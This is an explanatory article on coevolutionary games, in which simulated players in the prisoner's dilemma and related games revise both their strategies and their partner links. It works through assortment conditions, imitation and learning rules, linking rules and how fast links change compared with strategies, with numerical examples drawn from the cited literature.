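# Coevolutionary games: modelling learning agents that change both their behaviour and their partners

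## Games in which players change both their behaviour and their partners

A coevolutionary game is a mathematical model of a population whose members repeatedly play a game with one another and revise both how they act and whom they play with. Each kind of change affects the other. Players leave partners who treat them badly, and a player who keeps losing partners may no longer benefit from treating them badly. Physicists, biologists, economists and computer scientists have studied such models since about 2001, mostly to find out how cooperation can last among players who each look after only their own payoff. Ebel and Bornholdt's *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks* starts with a fish market, where a customer who has bought spoiled fish will probably go to another dealer next time. If enough customers do the same, selling spoiled fish is no longer profitable.

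### The prisoner's dilemma and the players

Behaviour in these models usually means a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. A cooperator loses c and gives its partner a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. The table shows what the row player receives.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
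| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But whatever the partner does, a player gets c more by defecting, with 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector.

A strategy is a player's rule for acting in the game. It may be as simple as always defecting, or it may use memory, as in Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population where some players always cooperate and the others always defect. Whether x grows or shrinks depends on how players revise their strategies, and the literature has two main accounts of how they do this.

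Under imitation, a player looks at somebody else's payoff and copies that player's strategy if it earns more. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, review many models with some noise in this step, so that a wider gap in payoffs makes copying more likely but players still sometimes copy a worse strategy. For a very large population the replicator equation gives the overall result:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

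Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators grows while they earn more than defectors, shrinks while they earn less, and stops changing once everyone acts alike, because there is then no other behaviour to copy.

A reinforcement learner tries different choices and comes to make the more rewarding ones more often, without copying other players. Many such learners keep a Q-value for each choice, an estimate of the reward that will follow from it, including in later rounds. After each round, the learner moves the estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the reward it now expects in later rounds.

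A learner's policy is the probability that it makes each choice in each situation. A learner with Q-values usually makes the choice with the highest Q-value and occasionally tries another. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate which small change in its parameters would raise the average reward, make that change, collect new experience and repeat.

### Random partners, a fixed network, and a network the players alter

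A strategy's payoff depends on whom its users meet. The simplest assumption is that partners are random, so everyone meets a cooperator with probability x. A cooperator then earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. Defectors therefore earn c more at every value of x, and under the replicator equation cooperation falls to zero from any mixed starting point. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) concludes that individual selection alone cannot produce cooperation in this game.

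On a fixed network, each player plays only with its neighbours. Players also copy only their neighbours, so cooperators tend to end up beside other cooperators, and they earn well inside these clusters. But clustering is not always enough to favour cooperation. In one common procedure, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Cooperation then has an advantage only if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* gives this rule for the case where payoffs have only a weak effect on who wins the place. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition holds on a large ring, where each player has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where each has four.

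If players can alter the network, a link lasts only as long as they keep it. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, justify this assumption by noting that in nature individuals often recognise one another, seek some out and avoid others. Players who can alter the network can respond to a defector by ending the link as well as by defecting in return. When partners are drawn at random each round, there is no lasting link to end. On a fixed network, a player can retaliate only by defecting, which also punishes cooperative neighbours in the many models where a player must act the same way towards all its neighbours. Ending a link hurts only the defector and frees the player to look for a better partner.

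Richter (2016) points out in *Analyzing coevolutionary games with dynamic fitness landscapes* that players cannot change partners if everybody plays with everybody, because only one network is possible. If ten players have two partners each, they can form 286,884 different networks.

### When cooperation pays

A short calculation covers all of these settings. Let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator always pays c and receives b with probability p_C, so it earns b·p_C − c. A defector earns b·p_D. Subtracting one from the other, cooperation pays if

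b(p_C − p_D) > c

The difference p_C − p_D is the assortment. It is 0 under random mixing and 1 when each kind of player meets only its own kind. Bergstrom introduced this index in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* for populations of players "hardwired" to cooperate or defect, and Nax and Rigos (2015) define it the same way in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*.

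If cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, cooperators earn more than defectors only when the assortment exceeds c/b, or one third. The assortment is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of doing so. Under random mixing it is zero, so cooperators earn 1 less than defectors, however many cooperators there are. If a cooperator meets a cooperator 80% of the time and a defector does so 40% of the time, the assortment is 0.4. The cooperator then earns 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 on average, and the defector earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

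*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* derives this inequality as a form of Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads if the benefit times the relatedness of the two individuals exceeds the cost. Relatedness here is a statistical measure of how far helpers meet other helpers, so the players need not be kin. Partners do not strictly have to be alike either. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) states the requirement as an association between carrying the cooperative trait and receiving help, whatever the reason others help.

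The condition requires cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, so a matching system that helps everyone find cooperators does little for cooperation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, give the example of a population split equally between two types, in which the first type meets its own kind 70% of the time and the second meets the first 60% of the time. If the first type are cooperators, both types meet cooperators more often than they would by chance, but the assortment, which is the difference between the two rates, is only 0.1. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 1.1 and defectors earn 1.8.

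The condition also means something different for a reinforcement learner than for an imitator. Under imitation, it is enough that cooperators as a group meet cooperators more often than defectors do, for instance because cooperators sit in clusters. A learner compares its own rounds of cooperating with its own rounds of defecting. If it sits in the middle of a cluster on a fixed network, and its neighbours do not react to what it does, its chance of meeting a cooperator is the same either way. Defecting then earns it c more from every neighbour, so it will learn to defect. For a learner, the 80% and the 40% must be its own chances of meeting a cooperator, depending on how it behaves. Partners can create that difference by leaving defectors, or by remembering and retaliating.

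### How behaviour and links feed back on each other

In a coevolutionary game, players produce the assortment by making and breaking links, so it is not fixed in advance. In a small example, 60 cooperators and 30 defectors have ten links each, 450 in all, and are mixed at random. On average, 200 of these links join a cooperator to a defector. Every player meets cooperators two thirds of the time, so a cooperator earns 1 per game and a defector earns 2.

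If the cooperators now break 80 of the 200 mixed links, and the players who lost a partner pair up again with their own kind, 40 new links form between cooperators and 40 between defectors. A cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator rises to 80% and a defector's falls to 40%, so the payoffs are again 1.4 for cooperators and 1.2 for defectors. No player has changed behaviour yet, but the new links have reversed which behaviour earns the higher payoff. Had the cooperators broken only 60 links, they would earn 1.3 and defectors 1.4, and defecting would still be the better choice.

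When cooperators earn more than defectors, some defectors imitate them and become cooperators, which changes the assortment again. A typical defector in this population has four links to cooperators and six to defectors. It keeps these links when it converts, so most of the new cooperator's partners are defectors. One conversion lowers the assortment from 0.40 to about 0.38. Four conversions lower it to about 0.32 if nobody changes partners in the meantime, and defectors then earn more than cooperators again. Cooperation can keep spreading only if the new cooperators drop their old defecting partners.

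The loop does not inherently favour cooperation, and the outcome can depend on the starting point. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, a player looks at a small random sample of candidates and picks one with the same behaviour as its own if it can. For samples of two, their formulas give an assortment of 2x(1 − x), which is highest when the population is evenly split. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only while they make up between about 21% and 79% of the population. Below 21%, cooperators meet each other too rarely and die out. From any starting point above 21%, their share settles at 79%. Samples of ten widen the range to roughly 4% to 96%, but no sample size makes full cooperation stable, because a single defector among cooperators can meet only cooperators and earns 3 while they earn 2.

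That model favours cooperators by having defectors choose other defectors, which no self-interested player would do. If defectors also took a cooperator whenever they saw one, both kinds of player would meet cooperators equally often, the assortment would be zero, and cooperators would again earn 1 less than defectors. Perc and Szolnoki warn against linking rules of this sort, because they make the success of cooperation unsurprising, and ask modellers to assume that defectors are just as skilled at choosing partners. When both are equally skilled, choice alone does not help cooperators, who also need some way to refuse defectors or leave them.

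In Nax and Rigos's model, assortment itself evolves, through a kind of vote rather than partner choice. Players who did well with a partner of their own kind tend to vote for more assortment, and players who did well against the other kind tend to vote for less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stable end points are full assortment with everybody cooperating and random matching with everybody defecting. A defector who has just exploited a cooperator votes to keep the mixing that made this possible, so defection can become entrenched just as cooperation can. Nax and Rigos attribute the all-or-nothing result to their assumption that changing or maintaining assortment takes no resources, and they expect that changing networks may behave differently.

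### Where the idea came from

Perc and Szolnoki date the field from two models. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel published the earlier one in 2001, in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*. They placed 10,000 simulated players on a random network, 60% of them cooperators at the start, and had each player copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection, and it varied between 1 and 2 for exploiting a cooperator. (They call this last payoff b, but it is not the benefit b used above.) Only dissatisfied defectors could change partners, by replacing a neighbour who also defected with a random player.

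When players had eight links on average and the reward for exploitation was 1.35, 58% of them cooperated on a fixed network and 99% on the changing one. At a reward of 1.75, the figures were 3% and 98%. Cooperation was higher on the changing network even though only defectors could change partners, which they did to look for victims. When a searching defector landed next to a rich cooperator, it copied the cooperator, who then had another cooperating partner. Repeated many times, this produced what Zimmermann and colleagues call leaders, cooperators with far more links than anyone else. At the highest reward they tested, 1.95, the leader had 72 links on average and the best-connected defector had 14.

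The average defector still earned more than the average cooperator, so cooperation would have lost under the replicator equation, and the assortment condition alone would not have predicted its survival. That condition compares averages and applies when everyone plays the same number of games. Here payoffs added up over all of a player's links and only the richest neighbour mattered, so a few very well-connected cooperators could keep the others cooperating.

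Leaders could also spread defection. If a defector with a higher payoff than the leader became its neighbour, the leader switched to defection and the players who had been copying it followed. Zimmermann and colleagues saw such cascades when links changed slowly and the payoff for exploitation was high. Cooperation usually recovered, but in some runs the whole population ended up defecting and kept changing partners indefinitely, with no cooperators left to exploit. The high levels of cooperation also depended on starting with many cooperators. Using a later version of the model, Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, again found that disturbing a leader could cause a crisis that spread through the whole network.

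The players in Ebel and Bornholdt's 2002 model are closer to learners. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember their partner's last move. Every so often, a player tries a random new strategy or replaces its worst partner with a random new one, and keeps the change only if its own payoff rises. The population settled into a state where Tit-for-Tat dominated and no player could gain by changing its strategy or its partners. Ebel and Bornholdt called this a network Nash equilibrium, after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

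It is unclear how much of that cooperation came from the choice of partners. In a companion paper, *Co-evolutionary games on networks*, Ebel and Bornholdt (2002) found cooperative equilibria on networks that never changed, as long as the payoff for exploitation was not too high. Tit-for-Tat probably explains most of the cooperation in both papers.

The term "coevolutionary" is used loosely. It appears in the title of the companion paper, even though only the players' strategies evolve there. Perc and Szolnoki use it for any game in which some other property changes along with the strategies. Their review covers growing populations and players who acquire reputations, move around, or gain influence as they age. Richter keeps the term for games in which players may change their network of partners as well as their strategies, and "coevolutionary game" has that narrower meaning from here on.

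## Specifying the game, the learning rule and the linking rule

The modeller of a coevolutionary game must choose the payoffs of each game, how payoffs combine when a player has several partners, and how players revise their strategies and links. Richter points out that the payoff table, the list of strategies and the matrix of who is linked to whom fix every payoff in a round. If none of them changed, the next round would be the same. All change between rounds therefore comes from the revision rules, and details that papers mention only in passing, such as who copies whom, can determine whether cooperation survives.

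### The game

Most of the games have two players and four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation to defect, and the cooperator gets S. The ranking of the four payoffs defines the game.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
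| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect |

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) describes two motives for defecting: greed, where T exceeds R, and fear, where P exceeds S. Players have reason for greed in the snowdrift game, fear in the stag hunt, and both in the prisoner's dilemma, so the prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of the three for cooperation.

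The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck in the snow. In one example, getting out adds 2 to each driver's payoff, and shovelling subtracts 1, split equally if both shovel. Two shovellers then get 1.5 each, a lone shoveller gets 1, an idle driver with a shovelling partner gets 2, and two idle drivers get nothing. With random partners, two thirds of the population end up shovelling, so some cooperation survives without any choice of partner. In the stag hunt, full cooperation is stable once a population reaches it, and the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. The prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly what partner choice adds, because random matching leaves no cooperation there. Perc and Szolnoki still recommend trying a new mechanism on several games, because the order of payoffs is hard to establish in the field.

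In every game, a player earns at least as much from a cooperating partner as from a defecting one, but the size of the difference varies. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) includes an extreme snowdrift game in which a cooperator earns 1 from either kind of partner. Cooperators in that game have no reason to leave defectors, and cooperation levelled off at about 80%.

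The payoffs used so far, with benefit b and cost c, correspond to T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Many papers instead use a "weak" prisoner's dilemma with R = 1 and P = S = 0, and write b for the temptation T. This version has only one parameter to vary, but a cooperator facing a defector loses nothing, so it gains by leaving only if it finds a cooperator.

In a public goods game, a group of G players plays at once. Each cooperator pays an amount a into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all G players. If n players cooperate, each player receives r·n·a/G, and a cooperator's net payoff is r·n·a/G − a. With G = 5, r = 3 and a = 1, a player whose four companions all contribute gets a net payoff of 2 by contributing and 2.4 by keeping its money.

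Group games suit models of shared resources, but they make it harder for a player to get away from a defector. In the usual set-up, every player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) note in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that this effectively connects players who have no direct link. A player who cuts its link to a defector may therefore meet that defector again in a group hosted by a neighbour they share.

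### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

When players have different numbers of partners, a modeller can either add up each player's payoffs or average them. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a cooperator has eight partners, half of them defectors. It earns 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4 in total, or 0.5 per game. A defector with one cooperating and one defecting partner earns 3 in total, or 1.5 per game. The defector will tend to copy the cooperator if the modeller sums payoffs, but the cooperator will tend to copy the defector if the modeller averages them.

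In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) argues that adding up a player's payoffs rewards playing often, whether or not the player plays well. He tested this on fixed scale-free networks, which were known to favour cooperation. In these networks, a few players have very many links and most have few. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and Masuda subtracted a fixed amount from a player's payoff for each link. With a temptation of 1.5, well-connected players stopped scoring higher than the others when the deduction reached about 0.24 per link. At a deduction of 1, the networks no longer helped cooperation. The same deductions made no difference where every player had eight links.

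A fee per game subtracts the same amount from every entry in the payoff table. This makes no difference when everyone plays equally often, but it matters when some players have more links than others. Two tables that look like the same prisoner's dilemma can therefore give different results. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) uses R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, which is the table for b = 3 and c = 1 with 1 added to every entry. The addition raises an exploited cooperator's payoff from -1 to 0, so an extra game never lowers anyone's total.

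Averaging payoffs removes the reward for being well connected and most of the advantage of scale-free networks. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports that when cooperators started out rare, a higher average number of links reduced cooperation under summed payoffs but increased it under averaged payoffs.

With averaging, a second good partner adds nothing to the payoff of a player who already has one. Averaging also gives players odd reasons to cut links. A defector with two cooperating partners and one defecting partner raises its average from 2 to 3 by dropping the defector, although its total stays at 6. Summing is more natural if each link is a separate opportunity to earn, and averaging is more natural if a player has a fixed amount of time to divide among its partners. Richter avoids the problem by giving every player the same number of partners at all times,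 but this also prevents any player from becoming popular or isolated.

### How strategies change

The most common imitation rule is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. Player i compares its payoff Π_i with the payoff Π_j of a neighbour j and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Π_j − Π_i)])

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, players ignore payoffs and copy with probability one half. At very large β, they always copy a neighbour with a higher payoff and never one with a lower payoff. Some papers use the noise K = 1/β instead. The rule is popular because a single parameter covers the range from random copying to strict comparison of payoffs.

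With summed payoffs, however, the same β makes well-connected players respond more strongly to the same payoff difference per game. If a player and its neighbour have two links each and the neighbour earns 1 more per game, the payoff gap is 2 and, with β = 0.1, the player has a 55% chance of copying the neighbour. If they have 20 links each, the gap is 20 and the chance is 88%. Each player's effective noise therefore changes as its number of links changes during a run.

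Perc and Szolnoki describe an alternative in which a player copies only a neighbour with a higher payoff, with probability (Π_j − Π_i)/(k(T − S)), where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of links. In the example, this gives a probability of 25% in both cases when b = 3 and c = 1. The disadvantage is that a modeller can no longer adjust the noise. Zimmermann and colleagues' players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, which removes noise altogether, so very small differences in payoff can determine what a player does.

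It also matters which of the two players copies the other. *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (Takesue, 2017) compared two versions of a model that draws a random player and then one of its neighbours. In the first version the player could copy the neighbour, and in the second the neighbour could copy the player. On a fixed network where everyone had eight links, the two versions gave the same result. When pairs of defectors could also break their link and look for new partners, with a temptation of 1.3 and relinking in half of all steps, the first version led to full cooperation and the second to widespread defection. Defectors lose links in this model, so cooperators end up with more links than defectors. Players with many links are more likely to be drawn as the neighbour, so cooperators are more often models for others in the first version and imitators in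 the second.

Links that vary in strength raise a similar problem, because a player with more total link weight may revise its strategy faster. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, prevent this by dividing the rate of change by the player's total link weight. They still sum the payoffs, so well-connected players keep their payoff advantage.

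An individual learner needs no information about what others earn. In Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's model, the probability that a player keeps or cuts a link has the same form as the Fermi rule, but it compares the player's own two Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the payoff from one link, whereas imitation compares total payoffs, so Leung and colleagues expect the two strength parameters to differ about 30-fold when players have 30 partners on average.

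Individual learning is the natural choice for studying self-interested learners, but it adds parameters, such as how fast players learn and how much they explore. Some models combine individual learning with imitation. In Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's model, players learn which links to cut but imitate one another's moves in the game. The results show that self-interested players can learn whom to leave, which is weaker than showing that they learn to cooperate.

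### How links change

A linking rule must specify who can end a link. In Leung and Turrini (2024), *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, either player can opt out and get a random new partner. In the model by Santos and colleagues, a player wants to drop any partner who defects, but if the partner wants to stay, the Fermi rule makes the player with the higher payoff more likely to prevail. A defector with the higher payoff can therefore keep a cooperator for a while.

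Whether a new partner must consent to a link gets less attention. In most of these models the new partner has no say, and in Leung, Turrini and colleagues' model a player cannot refuse anyone who picks it. Defectors can then always find new partners to exploit. If both sides had to agree, a defector with a known record might find nobody to play with. A consent rule can therefore make cooperation much easier, depending on what players can observe.

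An agent that drops a partner usually replaces it with a random member of the population. Santos and colleagues instead choose a random neighbour of the dropped partner. They reason that people tend to meet friends of friends, and that a defector's neighbours are good candidates because defectors seek out cooperators too.

Breaking a link may directly reduce a player's payoff, and it may leave the player with no one to play. The isolation payoff is what a player receives in a round in which it plays nobody. In Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's model, only one of two separated players gets a new partner, and the other receives 0 for that step. Mutual defection also gives 0 in this model, so a defector does equally well alone or against another defector. If a modeller adds c to every other payoff and leaves the isolation payoff at 0, isolation becomes worse than mutual defection and as bad as being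 exploited. The isolation payoff can therefore also change what players learn. Masuda notes that if each link reduces a player's payoff enough, every player should cut all of its links.

Many models prevent isolation by not letting any agent lose its last link, but this can trap defectors together. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini found that when they imposed a rule of always leaving defectors and let links change very quickly, cooperation fell again. Some defectors had ended up in pairs cut off from everybody else, unable to leave each other and with no cooperator to copy.

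Four simple linking rules recur in the work on learning agents. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) defines them by what the two partners have just done.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only one cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Always stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
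| Always switch | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini define the same rules by the partner's move alone, so an Out-for-Tat player keeps any partner who cooperated, even after defecting itself. The two definitions lead to the same separations if everyone follows the same rule and either player can leave. They differ in mixed populations, where an Out-for-Tat player may defect against a cooperator who always stays. That link survives under the second definition and breaks under the first. Whether Out-for-Tat makes cooperation more rewarding for a learner depends on how long partnerships can last and how much players differ.

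### One strategy for all partners or one for each

In many models, a player must treat all its partners alike, so cutting a link is its only way to punish a single defector. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2018) make this assumption in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*. It keeps the mathematics manageable because each player is either a cooperator or a defector. The assumption suits a firm that sells the same product to everyone better than a person who can be kind to one colleague and unhelpful to another.

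In the model by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, players can base their move on the last move they recorded from that partner, so they can cooperate with one partner and defect against another, and can learn Tit-for-Tat. This is more realistic for agents that recognise one another, but makes the results harder to interpret, because cooperation may come from retaliation instead of partner choice. A modeller who lets players treat partners differently therefore also needs a run in which players cannot change partners.

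### Checking that cooperation is not built in

In the extreme case that Perc and Szolnoki warn against, cooperators link only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors. The assortment is then 1, so cooperation does better than defection whenever b exceeds c, which is true by definition. Published rules are rarely this extreme, but a reader can check any paper in two steps.

The first step is to check whether players would gain from each change the linking rule lets them make, and whether defectors have the same options as cooperators. In Lee and colleagues' main model, only cooperators can dismiss a partner. A defector linked to another defector would earn more from a cooperator but has to keep the link. A second version of the model lets links between defectors change too.

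Russell, Nugent and Bara's rule fails more clearly. They chose it because it quickly produces a network that favours cooperators. Links between two full cooperators go to strength 1, those between a cooperator and a defector to 0.5, and those between two defectors to 0. No self-interested player would choose these strengths, since cooperators would prefer no link to a defector and defectors would prefer a full-strength link to every cooperator.

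If b = 4, c = 1 and each player has 50 cooperators and 50 defectors as potential partners, a cooperator has a total link weight of 75 and earns 4 × 50 − 75 = 125. A defector has a weight of 25 and earns 4 × 25 = 100. Per unit of weight, the cooperator earns about 1.7 and the defector 4. The cooperator earns more in total only because the linking rule gives it three times as much play and the model sums payoffs. Assortment is negative, because a cooperator meets cooperators two thirds of the time and a defector meets only cooperators.

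The second step is to switch off the payoffs by setting β to 0 in the copying rule. The game then has no influence on who copies whom, so cooperation should be no more common at the end than at the start, on average over many runs. Takesue ran this test and found that when players copied random neighbours, the whole population ended up cooperating even if links rarely changed. When the neighbours copied the players instead, cooperation was suppressed. Neither strategy was favoured under only one rule, which picked a random link and let either end copy the other with equal probability.

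This result casts some doubt on earlier work by Santos and colleagues. Their players also copy random neighbours, and they cooperate more readily the weaker selection is. Santos and colleagues say this is because weak selection lets cooperators survive long enough to change partners, while Takesue suspects that the copying rule contributed. Both could be right, and a run with β = 0 for copying would show how much cooperation the rule produces by itself.

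A model has to pass both checks. A rule that links cooperators to other cooperators helps them by raising their payoffs, so it can look neutral when payoffs are switched off. Some rules treat both strategies alike and still support cooperation. In one that Perc and Szolnoki describe from their own work, any player who copies a neighbour loses all its links except the one to that neighbour, and every player occasionally gains a random new link. Defectors in a group of defectors get low payoffs, so a cooperator with a high payoff who becomes linked to the group can convert them one after another. Defectors cannot break up a group of cooperators in the same way, because cooperators in a group get high payoffs.

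### A model with six players

This example is small enough to work through by hand. Six players sit on a ring, each linked to the players on either side. Players 4 and 6 defect and the others cooperate. Each player takes the same action with all its partners. The game is the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, so a cooperator gets 2 from a cooperator and −1 from a defector, and a defector gets 3 from a cooperator and 0 from a defector. A player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all its partners, with nothing deducted for links. The isolation payoff is 0.

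After the first round, players take turns in order from 1 to 6. A player with at least one defecting partner drops one of them at random and links to a random player who was not already its partner. Neither the dropped partner nor the new one can refuse. This rule is a form of Out-for-Tat that responds to the partner's move and allows one change per turn. It applies equally to defectors and cooperators.

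Suppose player 1 drops 6 and draws 5. Player 3 then drops 4 and draws 6, the other defector. Player 5, now linked to 1, 4 and 6, drops 4 and draws 2. Players 2, 4 and 6 have only cooperating partners when their turns come, so they change nothing. Everyone then plays again with the same strategy.

| Player | Move | Partners before | Payoff before | Partners after | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
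| 1 | Cooperate | 2, 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2, 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1, 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 2, 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2, 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 4 | Defect | 3, 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | None | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | 4, 6 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1, 2, 6 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| 6 | Defect | 1, 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3, 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

When each player's payoffs are summed over its partners, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 6 before relinking. Afterwards, cooperators earn 3.5 and defectors earn 3. If the modeller averages payoffs over partners instead, cooperators earn about 1.4 and defectors about 1.5 after relinking, so defectors still earn more. Under summing, defectors would also earn more after relinking if the isolation payoff were above 1. Adding 1 to every entry in the payoff table, with the isolation payoff still at 0, would widen the cooperators' lead under summing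 from 0.5 to 2.

Players can now revise their strategies. If player 3 compares itself with player 6 under the Fermi rule with β = 0.5, the payoff gap of 5 gives it a 92% probability of switching to defection. If it instead compares itself with player 2, who also earned 6, it stays a cooperator. Player 4 has no neighbour to copy, so under imitation it remains a defector until another player links to it again.

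## Setting how fast links change compared with strategies

In the six-player example, every player had a turn to change partners before anyone revised its strategy, and this order helps the cooperators. Player 5 cooperates and starts with two partners, both defectors, who each earn 6 while it earns −2. If it compared itself with one of them straight away, with β = 0.5, its probability of switching to defection would be 98%. After relinking, it earns 3 and only one of its three partners defects. If it now compares itself with a random partner, the probability of switching is 27%.

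The timescale ratio is the number of link updates for each strategy update. Modellers usually set it by choosing at random, at each step of a simulation, which kind of update to make. Santos and colleagues, who write the ratio as W, pick a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a link update otherwise. At W = 0 the network never changes, and at W = 4 an average of four steps in five are link updates. With the same payoffs and rules, their populations ended in full defection at low W and full cooperation at high W.

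### A new game when links settle first

If links change much faster than strategies, a modeller can work out the effect of the network once and then leave the network out of the calculation. The method dates from 2006, when Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, described links by a rate of formation and a rate of death. Two players of types i and j who have no link form one at the rate α_iα_j, the product of their propensities to seek partners. An existing link dies at a rate γ_ij, which depends on whether each of the two cooperates or defects. If N_ij is the number of possible links between the two types and X_ij the number that exist, then

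dX_ij/dt = α_iα_j(N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ijX_ij

The first term counts new links, which can only form between pairs that lack one, and the second counts links that die. The number of links settles when the two terms are equal. The chance φ_ij that any given pair has a link is then

φ_ij = α_iα_j / (α_iα_j + γ_ij)

or formation divided by formation plus death. A player's expected payoff from each other member of the population is the payoff of the game times the chance that the link exists. Its total is therefore the same as if it played with everybody, but in a game with each payoff multiplied by the matching link chance.

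Suppose the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. All players have a propensity of 0.6 to form links, so links form at a rate of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Links between two cooperators die at a rate of 0.04 and all others at 0.54. The probability that two players are linked is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9 for two cooperators and 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4 for every other pair. Multiplying each payoff by the matching probability gives a new payoff table.

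| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| Player defects | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2.7x per possible partner and a defector earns 2.0x + 0.4(1 − x). Cooperators earn more once x exceeds 0.4/1.1, or about 36%. On a complete network that never changes, a cooperator earns 3x and a defector 1 + 4x, so defectors always earn more.

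In a finite population, chance can move the number of cooperators above or below the threshold. For 100 players who compare payoffs with random members of the population at β = 0.1, Pacheco and colleagues' formula gives cooperators a 0.3% probability of taking over if there are 30 of them at the start. The probability rises to about 70% if there are 40 and to more than 99.9% if there are 50.

With payoffs in terms of b and c, full cooperation is stable if

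1 − φ_CD/φ_CC > c/b

Pacheco and colleagues point out that this condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, but its left-hand side is the fraction of links a defector loses, not the assortment. When almost everybody cooperates, the assortment is close to zero, because nearly all of a lone defector's partners are cooperators, as are everyone else's. With link chances of 0.9 and 0.4, the defector has 56% fewer links than a cooperator and so plays fewer games. Defecting is worthwhile only if the defector gains enough in its remaining games to make up for this. For b = 3 and c = 1, the condition holds because 0.56 exceeds one third, and cooperators win from any starting share above 40%.

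The result therefore depends on adding up each agent's payoffs rather than averaging them over games. In the example with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, when half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.35 per possible partner and defectors earn 1.2. Per game played, cooperators earn about 2.1 and defectors earn 3. With averaging, defectors earn more at every value of x, however fast the links change.

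The death rates also need a justification. A defector earns 1 from another defector and nothing from an absent link, and in this model keeping one link does not prevent another from forming, so defectors have no reason to leave each other. If their links lasted as long as those between cooperators, the threshold in the example would rise from 36% to 56%. With b = 3 and c = 1, the lifetime of links between defectors makes no difference, because the payoff from mutual defection is 0. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) separately criticises the formation rates because they depend on how sociable each player is, so nobody prefers to befriend cooperators, which conflicts with empirical findings.

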